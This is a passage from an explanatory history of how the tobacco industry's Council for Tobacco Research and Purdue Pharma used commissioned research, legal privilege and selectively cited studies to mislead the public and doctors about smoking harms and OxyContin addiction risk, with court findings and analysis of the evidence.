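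McAllister pointed out that special projects cost less than 6 percent of what CTR spent on other research. But one paper or witness that helps to win a lawsuit may be worth far more to the companies than it costs. The lawyers also influenced ordinary grants. In 1978 CTR's directors authorised its legal counsel to make sure that research stayed within what CTR could legally do, and for several years counsel reviewed some grant applications. McAllister understood that these lawyers also represented one or more of the companies.

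### How lawyers chose and used studies

Hans Selye, a physiologist at the University of Montreal, was famous for his theory of how the body responds to stress. In 1958 he asked the tobacco industry for research money, and it refused. Some years later Edwin Jacob, a lawyer preparing the companies' defence against smokers' lawsuits, offered him $1,000 for a memo arguing that a striking correlation need not mean causation. Selye agreed to write the memo but refused to testify in court.

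In June 1969 Selye appeared before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. He opposed health warnings and restrictions on advertising, and suggested that smoking could help people cope with stress. CTR gave him a special project worth $50,000 a year for three years, and Canadian tobacco companies pledged the same amount. Jacob's firm represented Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and CTR itself, and according to SourceWatch, he helped administer special projects. Selye never publicly disclosed his work for the industry, though he may have believed everything he told the committee.

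A special project could also produce good science that the companies used selectively. In January 1972 Special Project No. 64 paid for a conference on the Caribbean island of St. Martin about why people smoke. Researchers from Columbia, Harvard, Johns Hopkins and elsewhere presented papers, which were published as a book the following year. William Dunn of Philip Morris, who edited the book, wrote in a summary for his company that most of those present accepted nicotine as the active constituent of smoke. He suggested thinking of a cigarette as a dispenser for a dose of nicotine. The industry continued to deny that nicotine was addictive, and in April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe it was.

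Managing research through lawyers could also keep it secret. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. If a lawyer commissioned a study, the company could claim that the proposal and correspondence were part of its legal defence and refuse to hand them over.

Company lawyers discussed this at a meeting in 1981. Besides CTR special projects, they paid for research through their own special accounts, and someone asked Jacob what the difference was. He answered that if CTR's scientific director liked a project, it became a CTR special project, and otherwise a lawyers' special project. Jacob gave another reason for handling the work of the pharmacologist Domingo Aviado differently. "We wanted to protect it under the lawyers," he said. "We did not want it out in the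 open."

Those remarks became public in February 1992, when H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, quoted them in a ruling. Privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, and Sarokin found enough evidence of fraud to let the plaintiff see documents about special projects. An appeals court set the order aside on procedural grounds. It also removed Sarokin from the case because he appeared biased after writing that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". Other judges reached similar conclusions about how the companies chose projects. In a dispute over 305 special-project documents, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) quoted an earlier ruling that the companies had selected the projects to further "the economic interests of the tobacco industry".

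*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, drew on internal documents from Brown & Williamson and its parent company, British American Tobacco. The researchers found that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. The industry used the results to get good publicity, draw attention away from tobacco, and influence policymakers, sometimes secretly. Because the documents included lawyers' memos to one another, they are better evidence about the projects lawyers handled than about the grants that CTR's board reviewed.

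### The memos of 1969 and 1972

In 1969 a Brown & Williamson executive drafted a proposal for a publicity campaign on smoking and health. He treated the dispute as a marketing problem in which the customer was the general public and the competition was the "body of fact" already in people's minds. "Doubt is our product," he wrote, because he considered it the best way to compete with those facts and establish that there was a controversy. He acknowledged that the company could not claim cigarettes were good for people, because it had no information to support that.

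He was explaining how to advertise and did not describe how CTR chose its research, so the memo does not show that CTR's scientists shared his aim. But it is unusually direct evidence of intent from inside a company that helped fund CTR.

Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, reviewed the industry's approach in a memo of 1 May 1972 to the institute's president, Horace Kornegay. In a passage that a federal court later quoted and SourceWatch reproduces, Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" that included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The strategy also included defending people's right to smoke and encouraging objective scientific research. In Panzer's account, paying for research was part of the strategy even when the research was sound.

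Panzer thought the strategy was no longer enough. Heavy smokers and congressmen from tobacco states wanted to believe that cigarettes might be harmless, but the industry had given them too little reason to. He proposed offering them two ready-made alternative explanations for the diseases blamed on smoking. The first, essentially Fisher's theory of 1958, was that smokers differ from non-smokers in their heredity and way of life. The second was that many factors, such as air pollution, viruses and stress, contribute to these diseases. The second is true of most diseases, but it does not make cigarettes harmless.

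CTR had recently considered a project that might support the first alternative. The Framingham Heart Study, which had followed the residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, needed money around 1970. Robert Hockett of CTR asked Reynolds's general counsel about supporting it as a special project, and told him that this "would have considerable public relations value in the scientific world". The study was excellent and the role of heredity was a legitimate question, so a scientist could have supported the same grant for different reasons.

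### Secondhand smoke

The companies had told juries that smokers chose to accept any risk, but they could not say this about a smoker's children or colleagues. In 1978 the polling firm Roper told the Tobacco Institute that public concern about harm to non-smokers was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced.

Takeshi Hirayama, a Japanese epidemiologist, published the first major study of passive smoking and lung cancer in 1981. He had followed 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years. Those whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about twice as often as those whose husbands had never smoked. The Tobacco Institute publicised a statistician's claim that Hirayama had made an arithmetical error. But that July, a Brown & Williamson lawyer noted that the scientific director of the German tobacco industry's association had told him Hirayama was correct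 and the institute knew this when it attacked him. The lawyer's note is secondhand evidence of what the institute knew, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

Industry lawyers and scientists later organised their own study of Japanese wives to check whether some women who said they did not smoke actually did, since this would have exaggerated the effect Hirayama found. This was a reasonable question. The paper appeared in 1995 under the name of one British consultant, who acknowledged money from tobacco companies but not how much company scientists and lawyers had contributed to the project.

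In 1988 Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR), which worked much as CTR did. Outside scientists reviewed many of its projects, while the companies approved others directly. The *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, from the U.S. Department of Justice's case against the industry, has a separate section on CIAR's special projects. The center also paid for research into other indoor pollutants, which helped the companies because an employer who blamed bad air on poor ventilation might buy a new fan system instead of banning smoking.

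The companies also paid consultants. Covington & Burling recruited scientists in Europe and Asia to speak at conferences, write to journals and advise officials, who often did not know about the payments. In the United States, the Tobacco Institute paid a ventilation firm, Healthy Buildings International, whose staff told local councils and legislators that tobacco smoke was usually a minor part of indoor air problems.

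Friendly politicians also helped the industry. While the EPA was assessing secondhand smoke, Representative Thomas Bliley of Virginia complained to its administrator about two Californian scientists. They had estimated that secondhand smoke caused 30,000 deaths from heart disease a year among American non-smokers, which Bliley called an "outlandish claim". He later helped carry out what Philip Morris called its "sand in the gears" strategy against the EPA's assessment. The agency never published the collection of papers the two scientists had written for, so they published their research in a journal in January 1991.

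These methods were easier to defend for secondhand smoke than for smoking itself, because the relative risk was much smaller. In 1998 the companies won in court when a federal judge in North Carolina threw out the EPA's finding on lung cancer, agreeing that the agency had chosen studies selectively and relaxed its usual statistical test. An appeals court reversed his decision in 2002 without ruling on the science, because the EPA's report was not the kind of agency action that courts could review. The European Environment Agency finds it striking how little the industry's methods changed between the early 1950s and the 1990s.

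### CTR's defence

By the 1990s many scientists were uneasy about tobacco money. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (*Science*, 1996) reported that the industry was giving scientists tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1994 an expert panel had recommended that the government stop funding cancer centres that accepted such money, and a few institutions had forbidden their researchers to take it.

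McAllister defended CTR's work with facts that its critics need to answer. CTR had funded about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions, who published mostly in peer-reviewed journals, including the best ones. In 1984 it gave $120,000 to Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, for work on genes that promote tumours. One of the board members who recommended that grant worked for the government's National Cancer Institute. The Surgeon General's 1964 report cited 38 publications from research supported by the TIRC. Later reports, up to 1994, cited CTR-funded work about 450 times. When the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, it cited 114 publications by scientists CTR had funded.

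Some of the research also went against the companies. CTR grants supported work that led to the main theory of how smoking contributes to emphysema. Even special projects produced unwelcome results. Alvan Feinstein of Yale found that biased interviewing did not explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Lars Friberg of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm used a registry of Swedish twins, which was ideal for investigating the inherited trait that Fisher had proposed. He reported strong correlations between smoking and both lung cancer and heart disease.

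On this evidence, CTR's research had some value, and CTR did not suppress every bad result. Some of the evidence against its board is also weaker than it looks. John Craighead, a pathologist, testified in the 1990s that he had resigned from the board in 1977 because its research paid too little attention to tobacco. In his letter at the time, he mentioned only other commitments, and he later asked to rejoin. In a 1980 letter, a Philip Morris scientist listed subjects for the industry to avoid, including attempts "to relate human disease to smoking". McAllister found no sign that CTR had received the letter, and CTR went on to fund such work.

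McAllister's answer on relevance is less convincing. In 1994 CTR's chairman, James Glenn, told Congress that no more than 10 percent of its grants had anything to do with smoking or tobacco. McAllister explained that Glenn meant experiments using smoke and studies comparing smokers with non-smokers, which scientists had done "decades ago". If that work was already done, CTR had good reason to move on to basic biology, but the companies had no good reason to keep telling the public that the question was open and that more research was needed. A citation by the Surgeon General does not answer this objection either, because his reports drew on all kinds of biology and the companies rejected their conclusions.

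Yeaman, who had dismissed the TIRC in 1963, became CTR's chairman in the 1970s. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes him calling CTR the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy". To work as insurance, CTR had to be convincing, which required real scientists and real published results.

### Judge Kessler's findings

The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written mainly against organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers "in most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held them liable on two counts, running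 a racketeering enterprise and conspiring to do so.

Kessler concluded that the companies had "Falsely Denied, Distorted and Minimized" the harm of smoking for decades, although they recognised it in their own documents. She found that there was no scientific consensus on the link with lung cancer until the 1964 report, whereas the government had argued that scientists had established the link by the early 1950s. Honest people could therefore disagree during the TIRC's first ten years, but in her view this did not excuse companies that denied what their own staff were telling them.

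CTR had defended special projects as legitimate research by respected scientists. Kessler discussed them, along with the preparation of witnesses, under a heading about research directed by the companies' "Executives and Lawyers". In her introduction, she wrote that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in the scheme. They told scientists what to study and what to avoid, found friendly witnesses and supported them with grants from CTR and CIAR, and often hid the connection. She also found that they had made baseless privilege claims over documents.

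CTR's publications and citations could not rebut this charge, because fraud concerns what a company tells people. The companies could pay for excellent work on tumour genes and still lie to smokers about what was already known. Kessler also treated CTR as more than a funder of research. Her findings have separate sections on its public relations and on its annual reports, newsletters and press releases. McAllister had conceded that CTR issued press releases about smoking and health in its early years, and that most of them presented Clarence Cook Little's view that experiments had not confirmed the case against cigarettes.

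On secondhand smoke, she found that the companies' internal records "recognized that ETS [secondhand smoke] is hazardous to nonsmokers", in a passage the American Lung Association quotes. She found more than criticism of weak studies, which the companies were entitled to make. She concluded more generally that they had denied the facts about their product "with enormous skill and sophistication", as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

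She also found it reasonably likely that the companies would break the law again, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The finding mattered because by then the government could seek only measures to prevent future fraud, not the companies' past profits. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

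### What replaced the council

CTR had stopped paying for research years before the ruling. In May 1998 the companies settled a suit by the state of Minnesota and agreed to dissolve CTR. It was formally dissolved on 6 November, and later that month the companies' much larger settlement with 46 states also required them to close CTR, the Tobacco Institute and CIAR. CTR paid its last grants by March 1999. McAllister testified that CTR sent about 341,000 pages to the Food and Drug Administration and put more than 1.6 million online. The lawyers had tried for years to keep many of the industry's papers private, but historians could now read millions of pages.

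The companies kept funding research. In 2000 Philip Morris began a new programme of outside grants, which CIAR's former director helped run. In 2017 Philip Morris International, by then a separate company selling cigarettes outside the United States, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years. Its first president, Derek Yach, had led tobacco policy at the World Health Organization. He argued that independent research on less harmful products, such as e-cigarettes, could help smokers who would not otherwise quit. The World Health Organization advised governments not to work with the foundation because of the conflict of interest.

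The foundation was open about who paid for it, and it addressed a real scientific question, since vaping is probably much less harmful than smoking. But its only major donor, Philip Morris International, also sold heated tobacco products and stood to gain if researchers found them a good substitute for cigarettes. The company later cut its pledge, and in 2023 it ended the arrangement with a final payment of $122.5 million. In 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It now says it accepts no money from the tobacco or nicotine industries, though the final payment left it with a large reserve of tobacco money.

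## Purdue's claim that under one percent of patients become addicted, 1980–2026

Purdue Pharma used a few weak studies to reassure doctors about OxyContin, whereas cigarette companies disputed strong evidence. By 1997 Purdue was claiming in its material for doctors that patients' risk of addiction was less than 1 percent.

Opioids are morphine and the drugs that act like it, including oxycodone, the active ingredient of OxyContin. People who take one every day for weeks usually develop tolerance, so they need more for the same relief. They also become physically dependent, and feel restless, sleepless and ill if they stop suddenly. An addicted person craves the drug and keeps using it despite the harm. Purdue misled doctors about both dependence and addiction. A patient can be dependent without being addicted, so counting patients with withdrawal symptoms doesn't measure how many are addicted.

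Doctors had good reason to want reassurance about addiction, because in the 1980s many of them feared it so much that they left people in severe pain, even people dying of cancer. The World Health Organization published a step-by-step guide to treating cancer pain in 1986, and doctors gradually applied it to other kinds of pain, as *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* recounts. According to *At a Crossroads*, a review of American opioid policy, people began to ask why doctors reserved opioids for cancer. In 1996 the American Pain Society started urging doctors to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" and check it as routinely as the pulse. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, later set standards for measuring pain. Purdue gave money to both organizations, but the undertreated pain they were trying to address was a real problem.

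### The studies behind the figure

Hershel Jick ran a programme at Boston University that monitored which drugs hospital patients took and what happened to them. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from him and his assistant, Jane Porter. Of 39,946 patients in their files, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Porter and Jick found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. That is 0.034 percent of the 11,882, or about one patient in 3,000.

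The 11,882 patients included people who got a single injection after an operation. Nurses controlled the doses, most patients took the drugs briefly, and nobody followed the patients after they went home. An addiction was counted only if it developed in hospital and a doctor or nurse noticed it and wrote it down.

If 8 percent of people who took an opioid every day for a year became addicted, Porter and Jick would still have found hardly any cases, because hardly any of their patients had taken the drug for that long. They would also have found hardly any if the figure were 0.1 percent. Their result is about equally likely either way, so it can't help a doctor decide which figure is right.

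David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told The Daily Beast that the letter had "no informational value" (*How This Doctor's Letter Kicked Off America's Opioid and Heroin Crisis*). That is a little harsh. The same article quotes Jick as saying the letter was useful for hospital patients, because nothing else like it existed, but did not apply to outpatients taking opioids for chronic pain.

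Purdue also relied on a 1977 study of headache patients by Jose Medina and Seymour Diamond. Their clinic had seen more than 2,000 people, but only 62 of them regularly took narcotics or painkillers combined with barbiturates. Thirteen of the 62, about a fifth, were dependent on the drugs or abusing them. The rate falls below 1 percent only if one counts every patient at the clinic, most of whom weren't taking such drugs regularly. Medina and Diamond had warned of a danger of dependency and abuse. In 2003 Diamond told the *New York Times* that Purdue's account distorted the risk of addiction.

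Purdue's third source was a 1982 survey of burn units. Samuel Perry and George Heidrich sent questionnaires to 151 units, asking how staff managed pain while they cleaned dead tissue from burns. The staff recalled no addiction among some 10,000 patients. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. With 10,000 patients, that would rule out any rate above about 0.03 percent, but only if the staff would have known about every case. Perry and Heidrich had no patient records and no definition of addiction, and a burn nurse has little way of knowing what a patient does six months after leaving.

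Doctors who favoured wider use of opioids often cited a fourth study, which did examine the relevant kind of treatment. Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley, of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, reviewed 38 patients who took opioids for lasting pain not caused by cancer, half of them for four years or more. In *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain* (1986), they reported that managing the drugs had become a problem in only two patients, both of whom had abused drugs before. They concluded that the treatment could be safe and humane for people with intractable pain and no history of drug abuse.

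Thirty-eight patients are too few to establish that addiction is rare. If 5 percent of such patients became addicted, a group of 36 would contain no cases about one time in six (0.95^36 ≈ 0.16). Portenoy and Foley also reviewed only patients who were still on the treatment, which left out anyone who had done badly and stopped. Two-thirds of the patients took less than the equivalent of 20 milligrams of morphine a day, whereas Purdue later sold an OxyContin tablet with 80 milligrams of oxycodone, a larger dose by any usual conversion. The benefit was also modest, since fourteen of the 38 still had inadequate relief and few gained much in work or social life.

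| Study | Patients | How the researchers learned of addiction | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and Diamond, 1977 | 62 regular users at a headache clinic | Review of the clinic's patients | 13 dependent or abusing |
| Porter and Jick, 1980 | 11,882 hospital patients given at least one narcotic | Notes in hospital files | 4 |
| Perry and Heidrich, 1982 | About 10,000 burn patients | Staff memories | None |
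| Portenoy and Foley, 1986 | 38 long-term users | Review of past treatment | 2 with management problems |

Portenoy was careful in his early papers. In *Chronic opioid therapy in nonmalignant pain*, a conference paper from about 1990, he argued only that there was "probably a selected subpopulation" who could get lasting partial relief without toxicity or addiction. In a later review, *Opioid therapy for chronic nonmalignant pain*, he called the published literature "very limited" and relied partly on doctors' growing clinical experience. He formed this view years before OxyContin existed. He later took money from Purdue and other opioid makers, and in 2012 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that some of what he had taught was misinformation by the standards of that year.

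### How the 1980 letter spread

Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 articles that had cited Porter and Jick's letter by March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal had printed at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each article's authors had used the letter. In 439 of the 608 articles (72.2 percent), the authors cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 (80.8 percent), they didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

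Some authors claimed much more than Porter and Jick had. CBS News reported that one wrote that patients with pain and no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Juurlink, one of the researchers on the citation study, said that many authors had plainly not read the letter and that several had copied the reference from another article. The letter was hard to find, and even in 2008 a doctor had to look for a bound volume in a library. Busy authors could also get the claim they wanted from its title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics".

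Recent writers who are critical of opioids have made similar mistakes. *The opioid epidemic*, a review of how opioids reach the brain, describes the four addictions as cases documented after patients left hospital, which would make the letter much better evidence than it was. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* says Portenoy and Foley found no evidence of abuse in their 38 patients, though they had reported two problem cases.

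Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Purdue's promotion may explain part of the increase, but there were also more articles about opioids that could cite the letter. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears of addiction. That is plausible, but their citation count cannot show what persuaded doctors to prescribe opioids. Comparisons between states with different amounts of OxyContin marketing are better evidence on deaths. William Becker, a physician at Yale, wrote in the *BMJ* that faulty reasoning and cognitive bias had undoubtedly contributed to the crisis. Juurlink said that doctors deeply wanted to believe the message because relieving suffering is their job.

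Jick had no part in the promotion. He said in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* that no drug company had ever spoken to him about using the letter, and that he would not have published it if he had known what would follow. In 2017 the journal added a note warning readers that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter.

### What Purdue told doctors

In early 1995 Purdue ran focus groups with forty doctors to find out whether they would prescribe OxyContin for non-cancer pain. Some thought the drug's "biggest negative" was the potential for abuse. The company had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers, or less likely to cause withdrawal. These details come from the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, 2007), which Purdue accepted when one of its companies pleaded guilty.

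Purdue's trials had shown that OxyContin every 12 hours was about as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone every 6 hours. A medical reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." He thought OxyContin's only significant advantage was that patients took fewer doses. But the label the FDA approved in December 1995 included the claim that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

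The theory behind that sentence was reasonable. A drug that reaches the brain quickly tends to produce a stronger high, so a tablet that releases oxycodone slowly should appeal less to someone seeking a high. But the wording didn't identify who believed this or on what evidence, and the theory applied only if people swallowed the tablet whole. Crushing a tablet released 12 hours' worth of the drug at once, a larger dose than an ordinary pill gave. Purdue's own study found that someone could crush a 10-milligram tablet, stir it into water, draw the liquid through cotton and recover about 68 percent of the oxycodone. At the same yield, an 80-milligram tablet would give about 54 milligrams, as much as nearly eleven ordinary 5-milligram pills. Purdue nevertheless trained its sales representatives to tell doctors that extracting the drug for injection was harder with OxyContin.

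The representatives also used misleading graphs. Purdue wanted to claim in its launch material that OxyContin produced fewer "peaks and valleys" in the blood than ordinary oxycodone, beside a graph with a logarithmic scale, which makes swings look smaller. A swing between 10 and 20 units fills 40 percent of the height of an ordinary graph running from 0 to 25, but only 15 percent of a logarithmic one running from 1 to 100. FDA staff suggested showing both drugs so that readers could compare them, and in January 1996 Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim.

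In December 1998, Purdue again promoted the claim that OxyContin caused less euphoria and less abuse because it produced far fewer peaks and troughs in blood levels. A pharmacist hired to train all the company's district sales managers presented the claim with a drawing instead of the trial data. From 1999, some new sales representatives drew their own versions at headquarters. Some representatives went on to tell doctors that OxyContin caused no "buzz", that patients could stop it abruptly without withdrawal, and that doctors could use it to "weed out" addicts.

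In 1997 Purdue staff also discussed many doctors' mistaken belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine, when it is somewhat stronger. The belief helped sales. The staff knew it was wrong and decided to do nothing that would change doctors' minds.

The under-one-percent claim reached doctors and patients in several other ways. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in 2003 that Purdue had distributed thousands of copies of promotional videos in which a doctor said that opioids cause addiction in fewer than 1 percent of patients. FDA officials said that nobody had substantiated the claim. The GAO also found that Purdue had paid, directly or through grants, for more than 20,000 educational programmes on pain between 1996 and 2002. A course with a hospital's or medical society's name on it is likely to persuade doctors who would discount an advertisement.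 Purdue also mailed free copies of the American Pain Society's *Guideline for the Management of Pain in Osteoarthritis* with a covering letter from the company.

Purdue ran a website for patients called Partners Against Pain, which it described as an alliance of patients, carers and health workers. A booklet on the site responded to relatives' fears of addiction by defining addiction as taking a drug to get high, whereas the reader was taking it for pain. By that definition, a patient who takes the drug for pain can't be addicted, however compulsively he uses it. *Facts supporting call for a criminal investigation of Purdue Pharma in Canada* quotes a similar claim from a Canadian advertisement of September 2000, that drug abuse "is not a problem" in patients for whom an opioid is "appropriately indicated". No evidence could count against this claim either, because if a patient abused the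 drug, Purdue could say that the doctor should not have prescribed it.

In January 2001 Purdue began sending doctors a letter that described Porter and Jick's work as a survey of more than 11,000 patients "taken over several years". The researchers had collected their data over several years, but a reader could easily think they had followed each patient for that long.

David Fishbain and colleagues had already published evidence of higher rates in 1992. Their review of studies of chronic pain patients found rates of drug abuse, dependence or addiction between 3.2 and 18.9 percent. The studies varied in quality and did not all concern opioids, so they did not settle the matter, but a company that wanted to inform doctors would have cited them along with the letter.

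In July 2001, after reports of abuse and deaths, the FDA had Purdue remove the sentence about delayed absorption and add the agency's strongest type of warning. The old label had called addiction "very rare" in properly treated patients. The new one said it had "been reported to be rare", but that there were no data to establish how often it happened in chronic pain, which had also been true in 1995.

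Curtis Wright, who reviewed the original OxyContin application for the FDA and later became a Purdue executive, testified in 2003 that he still thought addiction to the drug was rare. He based this on federal treatment guidelines, which relied on Porter and Jick.

### Pseudoaddiction

A doctor would normally suspect addiction in a patient who demands more pills before the next dose is due, asks for a drug by name or exaggerates pain. In 1989, David Weissman and David Haddox proposed another explanation after treating a 17-year-old with leukaemia and pneumonia who moaned, complained and asked for doses early. His doctors were giving him 5 milligrams of morphine every four to six hours, and Weissman and Haddox concluded that he was in pain and wasn't getting enough medicine. They called this kind of behaviour pseudoaddiction, and recommended gaining the patient's trust and treating the pain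 properly.

That may well have been right about him, but the idea is much harder to apply to someone who has taken opioids at home for a year. The suggested test was to give more opioids and see whether the behaviour stopped. An addicted person also stops asking for drugs, at least for a while, after getting some. A person can also be in pain and addicted at once, and pain is a common symptom of withdrawal. A doctor who followed the test could therefore keep raising an addicted patient's dose and take each pause in the requests as evidence that the patient wasn't addicted.

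Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that used the term. None had tested whether the condition exists. Most accepted it, and only 18 made their own argument. Twelve of these supported the idea and six questioned it. Four of the supporters disclosed drug company funding and none of the critics did, which looks like the funding effect, but the numbers are small. If funding had nothing to do with an author's view, all four funded papers would still be among the twelve supporters about one time in six.

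Weissman and Haddox listed no company support for their 1989 paper, but Haddox later became a Purdue executive, and Purdue's material for doctors used the idea of pseudoaddiction. Of the 22 articles that disclosed industry money, nine named Purdue. Some early supporters changed their minds. By 2011, Steven Passik and colleagues accepted that doctors were using the term to excuse too many kinds of behaviour in too many kinds of patient.

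### The osteoarthritis trial

Purdue paid for a trial of OxyContin in 133 people with osteoarthritis. Sanford Roth and colleagues, including a Purdue employee, published it in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in March 2000. For two weeks, some patients took OxyContin at one of two doses and others took a placebo. Patients on the higher dose had less pain than those on the placebo. Then 106 of the patients entered a longer phase in which everyone took OxyContin.

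The longer phase included scheduled breaks, called respites, when patients stopped the drug and the researchers could check for withdrawal. In the published article, Roth and colleagues described two patients who had withdrawal symptoms after stopping 60 or 70 milligrams a day, and added that "withdrawal syndrome was not reported as an adverse event" during the respites. They concluded from this that patients taking less than 60 milligrams a day could stop without gradually reducing the dose.

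The sentence about the respites was accurate in the narrow sense that no investigator had entered "withdrawal syndrome" on the forms. But investigators had entered nervousness, insomnia, nausea, anxiety and diarrhoea, all of which withdrawal can cause. According to the study report that Purdue sent to the FDA in 1997, 28 patients (26 percent) had symptoms of some kind during at least one respite.

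In February 1999, 13 months before Roth and colleagues published their article, an affiliated British company sent Purdue an analysis that listed eight patients in the trial whose symptoms might have come from withdrawal. The analysts pointed out that patients become restless and sleep badly when their pain returns, so some of the eight might not have been in withdrawal. But they called withdrawal "a concern", thought it safer to over-report than under-report, and considered dependence no great problem "so long as abrupt withdrawal of drug is avoided". In the published article, Roth and colleagues told doctors that they need not avoid abrupt withdrawal at lower doses.

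Calls from patients supported the analysts. In May 2000 a patient told Purdue's medical department that they couldn't stop taking 10 milligrams twice a day without withdrawal symptoms. That dose was a third of what the article treated as the limit. Staff noted at least three such calls in two days. The following month Purdue sent the article to its entire sales force and listed the sentence about stopping without tapering as one of twelve key points.

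A second review reached Purdue in February 2001. It listed 11 patients in the trial whose records directly stated or implied withdrawal, about one in ten of those who had entered the longer phase. In March an employee asked a supervisor whether to write up the findings, or whether it would "add to the current negative press and should be deferred". The supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point." Between the second review and the end of June, Purdue gave its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

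This is a clear case of selective publication, and the documents also show what at least one employee was considering. The supervisor gave no reason for his answer, so the exchange doesn't quite prove that he was protecting the company from bad press. Continuing to distribute the article is harder to excuse, because by then Purdue's staff had read evidence against one of the article's main recommendations.

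### The guilty plea and the request for retraction

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin, which means selling a drug with false or misleading labelling. It admitted that from December 1995 to June 2001 some of its supervisors and employees, "with the intent to defraud or mislead", had marketed the drug as less addictive and less likely to be abused or to cause tolerance and withdrawal than other painkillers. The penalties came to just over $600 million, about a fifth of the $2.8 billion that OxyContin had brought in by mid-2001.

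Three senior executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. The law allows courts to convict a responsible officer who did not know about the offence, so the pleas don't establish what the three men knew. Prosecutors had recommended felony charges against them in a confidential 2006 memo, but the Justice Department did not bring them.

Purdue reached a second criminal settlement in 2020. It admitted, among other things, that it had paid doctors through a speakers' programme to prescribe its opioids (Associated Press, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, 2026). Purdue ceased to exist on 1 May 2026, and its factories passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which is barred from marketing opioids (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today*, 2026).

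Roth and colleagues' article remained unchanged, and other authors have cited it 247 times. Kolodny (2026), a physician at Brandeis University who has testified for plaintiffs against opioid makers, had twice asked the journal, now called *JAMA Internal Medicine*, to retract it. He and seven colleagues asked again in a letter of 29 July 2026. Failing a retraction, they wanted a formal correction telling readers that the full evidence did not support the article's advice on stopping suddenly. Two of the article's authors, Roy Fleischmann and Barry Bockow, signed the letter.

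The journal refused to retract the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won’t retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no ‘falsification’* (2026). A spokesperson for the journal said that reviewers had seen no evidence of fabrication or falsification. In early August an editor told Kolodny that the journal could not proceed unless every surviving author agreed. By then Fleischmann had changed his mind, saying that he had signed in haste and that the article was completely accurate. He had earlier told Kolodny that he had testified to a grand jury that he did not have all the information he needed to write it correctly.

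The advice on tapering depended on records that readers never saw. Omitting records that would change a reader's conclusion can mislead, even if the journal is right that nobody invented data. Requiring every author's consent is also hard to defend, because editors can retract or correct an article without it, and authors who were misled, or who misled others, may have reasons to refuse. The result of the two-week comparison with placebo is not in dispute, so a correction is easier to justify than retracting the whole article.

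### How many patients become addicted

The best support for Purdue's figure came years after its advertisements, from researchers with a reputation for independence. In 2010 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, published *Long-term opioid management for chronic noncancer pain* by Meredith Noble and colleagues. The review combined 26 studies covering 4,893 patients who had taken opioids for at least six months. In the studies that reported on addiction, 0.27 percent of patients showed signs of it. The reviewers concluded that addiction was rare in well-selected patients with no history of drug problems.

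They also called the evidence weak. Of the 26 studies, 25 had no comparison group, and most followed patients who had agreed to carry on after a short trial. Researchers often excluded people with a history of addiction, who are at the highest risk and whom ordinary doctors do treat. Nearly a quarter of the patients taking opioids by mouth dropped out because of side effects, and another tenth because the drugs didn't relieve their pain enough. Few researchers set out to look for addiction. They mostly recorded whatever problems came to their attention, as the investigators in Roth's trial did with withdrawal.

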